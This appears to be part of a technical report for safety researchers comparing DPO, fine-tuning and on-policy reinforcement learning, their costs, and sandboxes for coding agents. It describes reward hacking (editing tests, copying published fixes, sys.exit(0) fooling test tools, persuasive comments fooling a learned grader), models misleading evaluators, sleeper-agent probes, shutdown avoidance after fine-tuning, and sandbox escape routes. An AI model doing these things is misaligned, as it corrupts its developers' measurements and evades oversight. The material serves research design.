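Best-of-n sampling leaves a model's weights unchanged, so it cannot show what the model would learn from a reward. Offline training changes the weights and avoids much of the cost of reinforcement learning by using answers that already exist. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate those answers. DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), trains it on pairs of answers in which one is marked as preferred.

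### The DPO loss

Each training example has a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. The loss for one example is:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(preferred ratio) − log(rejected ratio)])

Each ratio is the answer's probability under the model being trained divided by its probability under the starting model. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability, and β is the weight of the KL penalty in RLHF.

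The formula comes from the RLHF objective. A policy that maximizes its average reward minus β times the KL divergence multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(reward/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1. Rearranging this gives the reward as β times the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's new and starting probabilities, plus a constant for each prompt. In the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a person prefers one answer to another is σ of the difference between their rewards. The constant cancels, so researchers can fit the policy to people's choices without a reward model.

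DPO can lower its loss while making the preferred answer less likely. At the start of training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.693. With β at 0.1, doubling the probability of the preferred answer and halving that of the rejected one lowers the loss to 0.626. Halving the probability of the preferred answer and reducing that of the rejected one to a tenth of its starting value lowers the loss further, to 0.616.

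### What DPO saves

DPO training computes the probabilities of existing answers instead of generating new ones, so a GPU can process all the tokens of an answer in parallel. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) concludes from an analysis of the operations involved that DPO runs much like supervised fine-tuning, while GRPO and PPO share the bottleneck of generating answers token by token.

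The table compares costs on the same model and prompts, using the hypothetical Qwen3-8B experiment priced earlier. That experiment has 1,600 prompts of 200 tokens each and answers of 2,000 tokens. The table uses Tinker's November 2026 prices, charges the starting model's pass over each answer at the rate for reading prompts, and leaves out the cost of scoring.

| Training | Answers used | Cost |
|---|---|---|
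| GRPO, 16 answers per prompt | 25,600 | $56.50 |
| DPO, one existing pair per prompt | 3,200 | $4.47 |
| DPO, one newly generated pair per prompt | 3,200 | $8.43 |
| DPO, eight newly generated pairs per prompt | 25,600 | $67.48 |

Most of DPO's saving comes from using fewer answers. DPO would cost more than GRPO if it used as many new answers, because it needs the starting model's probabilities and GRPO without a KL penalty doesn't. Reusing the generated pairs also saves money. Twelve DPO runs on one set of pairs would cost about $43, compared with $678 for 12 GRPO runs.

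Switching algorithms saves little time if the model still generates answers during training. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) reports the time per batch on two GPUs for several methods that do this. PPO took 14.10 minutes, GRPO took 12.85, and repeated supervised fine-tuning on new answers took 11.79, which is 8% less than GRPO.

### Does fresh data matter?

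In the original experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat PPO at summarization and single-turn dialogue. On-policy training has done better in most later comparisons.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, isolated the effect of fresh data. They trained policies with 770 million parameters both offline and on-policy, using IPO, a relative of DPO with a squared loss, in both cases. The on-policy runs trained on new answers from the current policy. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a larger "gold" model labelled the original pairs instead of people. A smaller preference model, trained on those labels, judged the new answers in the on-policy runs.

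On-policy training reached a higher peak quality than offline training on all four datasets, and it generally did better at the same KL divergence. The team tried many settings for offline training and only one for on-policy training, so poor tuning of the offline runs is unlikely to explain the gap. But they did not match the methods by compute, so the result does not show which gives more improvement per dollar.

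They then tested five explanations for the gap:

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy data covers a wider range of answers | Save all the on-policy data, shuffle it and train offline | Little improvement on three of four datasets |
| The offline answers are poor | Train offline on answers from a fully trained on-policy model | Win rate stayed low |
| Offline policies are worse at ranking answers | Compare ranking accuracy with the quality of what the policy writes | Little correlation |
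| The loss compares pairs | Imitate only the better answer in each pair | Gap remained, except on chatbot comparisons |
| The policy is too small | Train policies of up to 11 billion parameters | Gap shrank slowly |

The shuffling test is the most informative, because the on-policy and offline runs used the same answers in a different order. Mild shuffling did no harm but heavy shuffling did, so a policy evidently benefits from training on answers close to what it would currently write, even if they don't come from the latest weights. Coverage may still matter in some settings. When the team imitated only the better answers, shuffled data worked about as well as on-policy training.

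Offline training worked well only when at least one answer in each pair came from the starting model. Higher-quality offline answers did not help. A safety researcher using DPO should therefore generate pairs from the model under study before relying on a downloaded dataset. This would add $3.96 to the cost of the example above.

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, found larger differences between DPO and PPO on harder tasks. They tested safety with Llama 2 7B and competitive programming with Code Llama 34B. For each programming problem, they generated 1,000 programs with the model, ran them on the public tests and submitted ten. Iterative DPO generates and labels new pairs between rounds of training.

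| Method | Safe answers | Helpfulness score | CodeContests problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 52.1% | −2.12 | 15.2% |
| DPO | 95.8% | −2.86 | 0.0% |
| Iterative DPO | 99.9% | −2.96 | 3.2% |
| PPO | 99.5% | +1.69 | 22.4% |

The DPO model's programs became meaningless fragments. Its training pairs came from the dataset, so they could be very different from what the model would write. Similar mismatches hurt DPO on the safety task. Only 55.4% of its answers were safe when it started from a model fine-tuned on general instructions, and 71.8% were safe after further fine-tuning on safe answers from the same dataset. Filtering the pairs as well raised this to 95.8%.

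Xu and colleagues give a small example of how DPO can go wrong. Suppose a model gives answers A and B half the time each, never gives C, and is trained on a single pair in which A is preferred to B. The DPO loss reaches its minimum whenever B's probability is zero, even if the model now gives C 90% of the time, because the pair contains no information about C. In on-policy training, C would be scored if the policy began to write it, and the KL penalty would also count against it.

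However, PPO needed careful tuning to do better. On introductory problems from the APPS programming dataset, the 34B model's pass rate fell from 38.6% to 18.0% under a basic version of PPO with a batch size of 64. Larger batches and two other changes raised it to 44.4%. A group that can afford only a small, poorly tuned on-policy run may get worse results than from fine-tuning.

### Overoptimization without a reward model

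DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but its results can still get worse with more training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They tested three offline methods (DPO, IPO and SLiC), each with seven values of β, and used GPT-4 to compare the summaries with human-written ones.

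Quality rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With weak KL constraints, the 6.9B models performed best after training on only a quarter of the data. The 1B model deteriorated soonest, and IPO was less prone to this decline than the other two methods.

The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning also fitted these results, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence fitted about equally well, so the formula's fit is weak evidence that the two kinds of training deteriorate for the same reason.

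Offline runs can therefore be a cheap way to study how optimizing for preferences goes wrong. However, researchers have to judge the model's answers at several checkpoints, because neither the training loss nor the model's accuracy at ranking pairs predicted the quality of the summaries.

### Refreshing the data every few rounds

Iterative DPO lies between offline and online training. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) reports that it consistently beat ordinary DPO, but that generating and labelling new answers each round made it expensive. In the Qwen3-8B example, four rounds with one new pair per prompt would cost $34 excluding labelling, still less than the GRPO run.

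*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes a semi-online version of DPO, in which the model that generates answers receives new weights every s training steps. At s = 1, every answer comes from the latest policy. In a 100-step run with s = 10, the generator would receive new weights ten times, and its answers would never come from weights more than about ten training steps old. Semi-online training is close to the asynchronous reinforcement learning that large developers already use, so the difference between offline and on-policy training is partly one of degree.

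*Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) presents repeated offline rounds as a compromise between a fixed dataset and continuous generation. They cost much less than continuous generation because the software can produce each round's answers in parallel. Reward hacking is also much less likely, because there are usually fewer than ten rounds. This helps developers but is a drawback for researchers who want to study reward hacking, because a policy that gets few chances to build on a newly found exploit may never show the behaviour.

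### Models fine-tuned to cheat

Safety researchers can also fine-tune a model on examples of cheating instead of waiting for it to discover an exploit. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor, Chua and colleagues collected over a thousand answers that exploit flawed scoring on harmless tasks, such as writing poems or simple functions, and fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and several other models on them. The models then exploited scoring in new situations and chose less knowledgeable graders when they could. GPT-4.1 also became misaligned in unrelated ways, such as fantasizing about dictatorship and trying to avoid being shut down.

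This resembles what Anthropic found after reinforcement learning in its production environments, but MATS researchers got a different result with GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5. Those models became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code, but not after learning to hack through reinforcement learning. Judging by that comparison, fine-tuning may exaggerate how much learning to cheat leads to broader misalignment.

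Insecure code harms the user but a reward hack may harm nobody, which weakens the comparison. The two methods also usually differ in how much cheating the training includes. A fine-tuning dataset may consist entirely of hacks, whereas Wong's environment gave Qwen3-4B the same reward for honest solutions as for hacks.

A fairer test would fine-tune the original model on answers from a model that learned through reinforcement learning to hack. Both models would then have learned from the same kind of hack, in the same words. Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on 10,000 of these answers, each at the 1,536-token limit, would take about 15 minutes on one H100, assuming the GPU ran at 43% of its top speed, as Ai2 achieved in pretraining. At $3.99 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $1, compared with about $48 for an on-policy run of 12 GPU-hours.

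### Why on-policy training changes a model less

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) ran a test of this kind in *RL's Razor*, but studied forgetting instead of misalignment. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, with either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO without a KL penalty. At the same accuracy on the new task, the GRPO models kept nearly all their earlier abilities, while the supervised models lost much more.

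On-policy training starts from answers the model already gives. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A 30% of the time, by method B 10% of the time, and fails otherwise. Keeping only its successes gives 75% A and 25% B, which is 0.92 nats from the starting distribution. No other distribution with perfect accuracy is closer. If a fine-tuning dataset uses only method B, a model that imitates it perfectly ends up 2.30 nats away.

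To find out which part of GRPO was responsible, the team compared four methods on the science questions:

| Method | Source of answers | Learns from wrong answers | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Current policy | Yes | Low |
| Imitating the policy's own correct answers | Current policy | No | Low |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Fixed data | No | High |
| SimPO, a relative of DPO | Fixed data | Yes | High |

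The source of the answers mattered, and learning from mistakes did not. In a small image-classification experiment, the KL divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. The figure was 71% for the language models. (Unlike the KL penalty in RLHF, this measure averages over the starting model's answers.)

A fresh model fine-tuned on answers from the GRPO-trained model forgot no more than that model had, so the data mattered more than the algorithm. In the image experiment, fine-tuning on labels chosen to minimize KL divergence even beat reinforcement learning.

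In studies of misalignment, a model fine-tuned on examples of cheating from another source may give harmful answers because it learned to cheat, or because the fine-tuning damaged its earlier safety training. A control model fine-tuned on honest answers from the same source would help separate these causes. Shenfeld and colleagues did not measure misalignment, and a small KL divergence does not guarantee that a model stays aligned.

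### RLHF and misleading answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared a model trained offline to deceive with models that were not instructed to deceive. The team used PPO to train 7B models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. For the questions, one reward model imitated careful evaluations of answers, and another imitated general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models. For programming, the team based the reward on passing the two simplest tests, to imitate how people checked programs.

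They then asked 35 people to judge the answers within three minutes and ten programmers to judge the code within ten. After RLHF, the evaluators approved more answers, but accuracy barely improved. They also accepted more of the wrong ones:

| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
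| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The RLHF models had learned to invent more convincing evidence for wrong answers and to write programs that were harder to read. A probe could almost perfectly detect flawed code from a "sleeper agent", a model fine-tuned to write such code when the prompt contains a trigger, but a similar probe did little better than chance on the RLHF models. If this result holds, catching a model deliberately fine-tuned to deceive is poor evidence that a detector will work on behaviour that arises during reinforcement learning.

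In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute this evidence, reporting major bugs that made the training unrealistic and very prone to reward hacking. When they corrected and repeated one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claim. They accept that training on human approval can reward misleading answers, but object to this particular demonstration.

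The probe comparison used the same disputed models, so it would also need repeating. Its result has another possible explanation. The sleeper agent wrote flawed code in response to a trigger, while an RLHF model may not represent its wrong answer as wrong. A deception probe would then have nothing to detect, even if the answer misled people.

### Inoculation prompting under each method

Researchers have tried inoculation prompting with both offline and on-policy training. The training prompts ask for bad behaviour, and researchers remove that request before testing, hoping the model has learned to cheat only when asked.

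In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the technique in supervised fine-tuning. For example, when the training answers contained code that worked only on the given tests, they changed the prompts to request such code. Across four settings, the models learned less of the unwanted behaviour and kept most of the useful skills.

| Experiment | Training | Outcome measured | Effect of the prompt |
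|---|---|---|---|
| Wichers and colleagues | Fine-tuning | The unwanted behaviour itself | Reduced in four settings |
| MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic | Production reinforcement learning | Broad misalignment | Reduced by 75–90% |
| Wong's 2025 project | GRPO on Qwen3-4B | Hacking after removal of the prompt | Modest, variable protection |
| AISI's reproduction | Reinforcement learning on an open model | Broad misalignment | Unclear |

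The results measure different outcomes, so they don't directly contradict each other. Anthropic measured misalignment outside the coding tasks, whereas Wong's team tested whether the hacking itself would stop once they removed the prompt. It sometimes did, but programming performance fell, and results varied widely between runs. Prompts that spelled out the loophole gave much less protection.

In AISI's experiment, the prompt that asked the model to hack produced the highest average misalignment, the opposite of Anthropic's result. As in AISI's other runs, though, misalignment was low outside the test about framing a colleague, and the margins of error were wide. With little misalignment to prevent, the experiment couldn't show a clear benefit from an intervention.

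The method of training could also change how inoculation works. In fine-tuning, the prompt changes only the context of a fixed set of answers, while in reinforcement learning it also changes the answers the policy writes. At Qwen3-4B's starting hacking rate of 0.09%, about 1.4% of groups of 16 answers would contain an attempt to hack. If an inoculation prompt raised the rate to 10%, 81% of groups would contain one. Training would then include many more attempts to hack and fewer honest solutions, which might explain the loss in programming performance.

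Wichers and colleagues found that prompts that drew out more of the bad behaviour before fine-tuning gave better protection against it afterwards. Researchers can therefore compare prompts by sampling from the starting model, without fine-tuning on each one. The rule may not carry over to reinforcement learning, where such prompts also speed up the discovery of hacks.

Inoculation during fine-tuning may hide misalignment in situations that the usual tests leave out. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes GPT-4.1 models fine-tuned on insecure code with a system prompt that called the model a "malicious, evil assistant". Earlier work had found that this prompt reduced misalignment in standard tests, but the models still behaved badly under some other system prompts, including a harmless one. The on-policy experiments could check for this without another training run, because testing a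 trained model under several system prompts requires only sampling.

A direct comparison of on-policy reinforcement learning and offline fine-tuning would use Qwen3-4B and the same loophole for both. Twenty on-policy runs with different seeds, half with the inoculation prompt, would take 240 GPU-hours and cost about $960. Fine-tuning 20 copies of the model on stored hacks, again half with the prompt, would add about $20. If the prompt protected only the fine-tuned models, the training method would explain the difference, not the model or the hack.

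### Choosing offline or on-policy training

Some questions are about offline training itself. Ai2 used DPO in training Olmo 3, so a researcher who wants to know whether a preference dataset makes such a model flatter users more can run DPO on that dataset. Researchers can likewise use supervised fine-tuning to study what happens when a developer's fine-tuning data accidentally includes hacks.

Offline training is also useful once a behaviour exists. Researchers can fine-tune many copies of a model on the same hacks to compare how far cheating spreads, or to screen detectors and countermeasures. The examples should preferably come from a policy that discovered the hack during reinforcement learning, and any promising countermeasure still needs an on-policy test.

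Researchers cannot learn from fixed data whether a policy will find a loophole, how long that will take, or how the policy will adapt to a monitor, because those outcomes depend on what the policy tries next. They can, however, save rollouts throughout an on-policy run and reuse them as data for many cheaper offline experiments.

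## Coding and agent environments: building the tasks and running the sandboxes

In the cheapest reward hacking experiments, such as Wong's, the policy writes one short program and a grader runs it. Developers also train models as agents, which work on a task over many turns by running commands, editing files or clicking through a website. Each agent rollout needs its own sandbox for several minutes, and someone has to build the task. Sandboxes can add substantially to the cost of the GPUs, and tasks from a commercial supplier can cost far more than the GPUs.

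### One software-repair task from start to finish

In a software-repair task, the policy receives a description of a bug and a copy of the code repository from before the bug was fixed. It earns a reward of 1 if its repaired code passes a set of tests and 0 otherwise. Some of these tests fail until the bug is fixed, and the rest check that the repair has not broken anything else. Researchers usually measure progress on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 such tasks.

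In *LEGO-RL*, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) timed 3,699 rollouts on tasks of this kind while training Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Each rollout starts from an image, a package that contains the repository and all the software it needs. The training system fetches the image and starts a container from it, which serves as the sandbox. On 50 tasks, the median set-up took 1.04 seconds with a ready-made image and 36.2 seconds when the system had to build the software first.

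Next, the system starts the harness, the program that connects the model to the sandbox. The model writes some reasoning and a command, such as a search for a function name. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the conversation and prompts the model for its next step. With a harness called OpenHands, the model took about 47 turns and 43,500 tokens per rollout early in training, and 83 turns and 90,900 tokens by the end, so the same task became more expensive.

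The system withholds the tests until the policy submits its repair, so that the policy cannot edit them. The system then copies the tests into the sandbox, runs them, records the reward and deletes the sandbox so that nothing carries over to the next attempt.

| Stage | Mean (seconds) | Median | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting the sandbox | 21.6 | 7.7 | 275.2 |
| Starting the harness | 4.2 | 4.0 | 8.4 |
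| Model turns and commands | 840.5 | 708.4 | 2,801.1 |
| Running the tests | 35.9 | 4.1 | 928.5 |
| Scheduling, clean-up and other work | 20.3 | 8.1 | 965.5 |
| Whole rollout | 920.4 | 770.0 | 3,189.1 |

Model turns and commands take 91% of the average rollout time. Starting the sandbox and running the tests are usually quick, but the tests alone take more than 15 minutes in 1% of rollouts.

### Where the GPUs wait

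Running commands probably accounts for only a small part of those 840 seconds. In *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Graviet, Pešut and colleagues (2026) ran fixed sequences of 150 actions, including file edits and tests, without a model. A whole sequence took 23.4 seconds in the fastest of four kinds of sandbox and 42.5 seconds in the slowest. Sequences would take longer in repositories with long test suites.

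While one rollout waits for a command to finish, the GPU can work on others. In the asynchronous runs by Du and colleagues, the median share of idle rollout slots was zero. But the trainers spent 41% of the time waiting for rollouts with the OpenHands harness and 66% with the Claude Code harness.

Synchronous systems lose more time because rollouts vary in length. In one job that processed tasks in batches, the slowest 10% of rollouts took 24.5% of the working time. The job stalled at the end of a batch 31 times, for a median of 38.7 minutes. In a 7.5-hour comparison, asynchronous training completed seven steps and synchronous training completed three, but the synchronous run's GPUs were slower at updating the weights. After correcting for that, the team estimated 1.9 hours per synchronous step and 1.0 hours per asynchronous step.

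At an hour per step, a full run of 126 steps would take more than five days. Du and colleagues trained each main configuration only once because of the cost, so their results don't show how much the outcome varies by chance.

Sandbox failures can also look like changes in behaviour. In one run, the validation score fell from 0.556 to 0.150 because a fault in task set-up let only 60 of 172 rollouts reach the tests. The policy had not become worse at repairing code. The main runs excluded rollouts that ended in time-outs or set-up failures, which made up 2.4% to 7.1% of the total depending on the harness. A study of cheating should report such exclusions, because if cheating is quicker than honest work, cheating rollouts will time out less often and the measured rate of cheating will be too high.

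### What suppliers charge for tasks

For an Epoch AI article in January 2026, Barber and Denain gathered information from 18 people at AI developers and companies that build environments. A task here is a prompt with a grader, and the environment is the software around it. Hundreds of tasks can share one replica of a website, but a coding task often has its own environment.

| Item | Typical price |
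|---|---|
| One task | $200–$2,000 |
| An unusually complex software task | $20,000 |
| A replica of a website | about $20,000 |
| A detailed replica of a product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| Exclusive rights | 4–5 times the non-exclusive price |

Several interviewees agreed on the price range for a single task. At those prices, the $7,909 that Wong's whole project cost would buy between 4 and 40 tasks. The evidence for the price of replicas is weaker, since the $20,000 figure comes from SemiAnalysis and the $300,000 figure from one interviewee.

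Part of the price of a task covers checking it for reward hacking. The interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important sign of quality. In a software-repair task, for example, the policy might look up the published solution or read later versions of the code that contain the fix. One founder said that "it takes many many iterations to check against reward hacking". Safety researchers who study cheating need just as much checking, because a task with one deliberate loophole is only useful if it has no others.

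Several interviewees also wanted tasks that the model solves in at least 2–3% of attempts, or at least once in 64 or 128. At a success rate of 2%, a group of 64 rollouts has a 73% chance of containing at least one success, but a group of eight has only a 15% chance. Researchers who can afford only eight rollouts per task therefore need easier tasks than large developers do.

### How much compute a task uses

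In August 2025, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, argued that large developers would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task, because they would spend about that much on the compute to train on it:

500,000 tokens × $15 per million tokens = $7.50 per rollout

$7.50 × 64 rollouts = $480 per training run

$480 × 5 runs = $2,400 per task

Three Mechanize employees argue that if a developer spends $2,400 on compute for each task, it makes little sense to save money by using a poor $100 task. Mechanize sells environments, so they have an interest in high prices.

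Each number in the estimate may be too high. The $15 was the public price for output from xAI's Grok 4, which may be well above xAI's computing cost. The 500,000 tokens were a forecast for the following year, and rollouts at the time averaged about 100,000. Erdil and colleagues took the group size of 64 from DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek's paper gives 16 rollouts per question for R1-Zero. With 100,000 tokens and 16 rollouts, the total falls to $120.

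Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated that training on a hard software task would use $10 to $1,000 of compute, based on 100 to 1,000 rollouts at $0.10 to $1 each. Greenblatt expected many tasks to be shorter than Mechanize assumed and developers to spend about a tenth as much on environments as on training compute.

Experiments on small open models cost even less. At Tinker's November 2026 prices for the similar Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, generating and training on 90,900 tokens costs about $0.23. Du and colleagues' policy attempted each task eight times in each of three passes through the data, which would cost at most about $5.50 per task. By Mechanize's argument, paying $200 for a task would be out of proportion to a run of this size.

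The $0.23 leaves out the cost of rereading the conversation. If a service charged for the whole conversation at each of 83 turns, a rollout would use about 3.8 million prompt tokens and cost another $1.70. Researchers who rent training by the token should check how the service charges for repeated text before they train an agent.

### Free tasks and the work of filtering them

Most safety researchers can avoid buying tasks. SWE-smith, a free collection, contains 50,000 tasks made by using language models to plant bugs in 128 repositories. Buying that many at $200 each would cost $10 million. In *Orchard*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a software agent at Microsoft using two other free collections. SWE-rebench V2 has more than 32,000 tasks in 20 programming languages, and Scale-SWE has 100,000 tasks.

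Many free tasks are unusable or have the wrong difficulty. Du and colleagues started with 36,884 candidates from the OpenSWE collection:

| Stage of filtering | Tasks left |
|---|---|
| All candidates | 36,884 |
| After rules on validity, variety and complexity | 22,806 |
| After checking that the software and grader work | 21,681 |
| After keeping tasks that a model solved one to three times in four attempts | 2,699 |

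Four attempts at each of 21,681 tasks come to about 87,000 rollouts, more than the roughly 65,000 in a full training run. Others can skip most of this work because the team has published its final list.

Du and colleagues trained one policy on 951 filtered tasks and another on a random sample of 951 unfiltered tasks. Only the policy trained on filtered tasks improved. Few of the unfiltered tasks could provide a learning signal, because the screening model had never solved 72.7% of them and had always solved another 13.4%.

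A task list that suits one model may not suit another, and it becomes less useful during training. With OpenHands, the share of groups in which all eight rollouts had the same result rose from 44.7% in the first pass to 51.4% in the last, mainly because the policy had learned to solve more tasks in all eight rollouts. Peng and colleagues ran their own model eight times on each candidate task and kept the roughly 2,000 tasks it solved one to four times.

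The model also needs some skill before training starts. In *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two 8-billion-parameter models on 8,000 free coding tasks, using ordinary GRPO as a baseline for their own method. Qwen3-8B went from solving 5.0% of SWE-bench Verified to 6.2%, a gain of six tasks out of 500. Klear-AgentForge-8B, which its developers had already fine-tuned for agentic coding, went from 26.6% to 28.0%, a gain of seven tasks. The second model is a better starting point for a safety study, because a model that can barely use the tools may never find a loophole to exploit.

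### Loopholes that a program can count

Software repositories contain loopholes that nobody planted. Before adding defences, Du and colleagues measured how often their agents used possible shortcuts:

| Behaviour | Share |
|---|---|
| Reading the repository's history | 4.6–20.5% |
| Editing test files | 2.4–19.4% |
| Downloading the published fix | 1.9% |

These figures are hard to interpret as rates of cheating, because programmers often read a repository's history to understand a bug, and good repairs often come with new tests. The grader was also faulty in about 2.5% of the tasks that Du and colleagues inspected. It applied the correct fix itself, so a rollout could pass without solving the task or cheating.

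Researchers could look for hacks by reading the transcripts or paying for a judge model to read them, but people are slow and judge models make mistakes. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted loopholes that a program can monitor. They gave models a simulated file system alongside a text game. In some games, one file contained the solution, and the program recorded a hack whenever a model opened it. In others, the game's code had a bug that let a player win unfairly. The check gives the same result every time and costs almost nothing.

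Testing one loophole doesn't show how often a model will exploit others. In tests of 12 models without further training, GPT-5.4 never opened the hidden solution but exploited a planted bug in 28% of trials. File openings can be counted exactly, but the count can overstate cheating, because it includes a model that opens the file while looking around even if it doesn't use what it finds.

The same approach would work for software repair. A researcher could leave the fix in a later version of the code and log every command that displays it, which would show whether the policy saw the fix. Comparing the policy's repair with the fix would suggest whether the policy copied it. A second environment without the later version would show how many tasks the policy can solve on its own.

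### Orchard and the price of running sandboxes

Agents usually run on ordinary processors, which researchers rent separately from the GPUs. They can pay a company for ready-made sandboxes or run their own on cloud machines. Orchard takes the second approach, using Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system for running containers across many machines. Peng and colleagues estimated the cost of 128 sandboxes over 240 hours, each with two virtual processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory, at April 2026 prices:

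| System | Price per sandbox-hour | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Modal (managed) | $0.335 | $10,305 |
| Daytona or E2B (managed) | $0.230 | $7,078 |
| Orchard on ordinary cloud machines | $0.109 | $3,362 |
| Orchard on interruptible machines | $0.022 | $673 |

Eight H100s for the same 240 hours would cost $7,661 at $3.99 per GPU-hour, so adding Daytona or E2B would nearly double the bill. Switching to Orchard on ordinary machines would save $3,716, but someone has to set it up and maintain it. At $100 an hour, the saving would pay for about 37 hours of that person's time.

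Interruptible machines are cheap because the cloud provider can take them back at any time. An interruption wastes the GPU time already used on the rollout. Long rollouts are also more likely to be interrupted than short ones, so discarding interrupted rollouts could push the policy towards shorter work.

Speed matters as well as price. In Peng and colleagues' tests, a command took an average of 0.28 seconds on Orchard, 0.75 on E2B and 2.05 on Modal. Over 83 turns with one command each, that comes to 23, 62 and 170 seconds. Orchard also ran 1,000 sandboxes at once without a failure, but each ran only four commands, far fewer than a real rollout needs.

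Graviet and colleagues, who work at Daytona, found that a commercial hosted sandbox started fastest. For a trivial command, a cloud virtual machine, the slowest option, took up to 110 times as long to start. On a realistic repair task, which includes downloading the repository and running tests, the hosted sandbox was only about 1.9 times as fast as the virtual machine. Each team has an interest in its own kind of system, so researchers should time a few of their own tasks before choosing.

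These differences add up for a large developer. Over a million rollouts of 150 actions each, the slowest sandboxes use 5,316 more hours of sandbox time than the fastest. For an experiment with 25,600 rollouts, the difference is 136 hours, or about $31 at Daytona's price. On a small project, slow sandboxes cost money mainly by leaving GPUs idle.

### Lighter sandboxes

Storage can be an obstacle before training begins. SWE-Gym, an early collection of about 2,400 tasks, needs a separate image for each task and takes up 6 terabytes. SWE-smith shares images between tasks and needs 295 gigabytes for 50,000 tasks.

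*SWE-MiniSandbox* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reduced SWE-smith's storage to 13.5 gigabytes by doing without containers. The system gives each rollout a private folder and uses Linux features to hide other files from that rollout. It stores only the Python packages each task needs, often about 100 megabytes. Only about 20,000 of the 50,000 tasks worked with the default installation commands, and the team dropped the rest.

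The average preparation time fell from about 89 seconds to 24, and the average rollout time for a 7B model fell from 355 seconds to 253. Models trained in the two kinds of sandbox reached similar scores.

The weaker separation could be a problem for safety research because each private folder includes links to some of the host machine's system directories, and a policy rewarded for finding loopholes may try to escape through them. A virtual machine is a stronger barrier but slower to start.

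Agents that use websites and desktop programs need heavier sandboxes, because each rollout normally runs its own copy of the whole application. Yan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Sandbox*, let rollouts share one running application while keeping each rollout's files, database changes and login sessions separate. On VisualWebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, the savings with eight rollouts at once were large:

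| Measure | Docker containers | CUA-Sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation time | 10.4 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| Time for the whole batch | 44.8 seconds | 7.2 seconds |
| Memory per environment | 1,745 MiB | 190 MiB |
| Added storage per environment | 6,504 MiB | 12.9 MiB |

Sharing works only if the system tracks everything a rollout can change. If it misses something, one policy's cheating could alter another rollout's task or score. The two systems also appear not to be fully equivalent. Across four models and three benchmarks, CUA-Sandbox had higher success rates in all 12 comparisons, by up to 10 percentage points. If the systems differed only by chance, all 12 would favour CUA-Sandbox about one time in 4,000. Yan and colleagues present these results as evidence that sharing preserves performance, but they also suggest that something about the tasks or their timing had changed. After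 reinforcement learning, the gap was at most 0.56 points.

### Replacing real execution with a model

*SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) went further and stopped running the repository's code during training. A simple sandbox still handles reading and editing files. When the policy tries to run a program, one language model predicts the output. When the policy submits its repair, another predicts the test results and assigns the reward. Both models were trained on records of real agents working in containers.

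Simulating the environment removes the need to build an image for each task, so researchers can use repositories whose software is difficult to install. Supervised fine-tuning in the simulated environment raised the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks that Qwen2.5-Coder-32B solved from 6.2% to 52.0%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 55.0%. Because most of the gain came before reinforcement learning, the result is only modest evidence that simulated rewards can replace real tests.

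Sun and colleagues kept file operations out of the simulation because a language model might invent files or their contents and badly mislead the agent. Predicted program output can be wrong in the same way. The simulator is also given the correct fix, so its predictions might contain hints for the policy that real program output would not.

The simulated grader is the bigger problem for research on reward hacking, because it is a learned reward model and a policy can learn to write code that only looks as if it would pass. A call to `sys.exit(0)` that makes a real testing tool report success may not work on the simulator, while a persuasive code comment that has no effect on real tests may work. The experiment would then measure the simulator's weaknesses instead of the original environment's. Replacing containers with language models also moves work from cheap processors to GPUs, so it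 may save storage and set-up effort without saving money.

### What whole training runs cost

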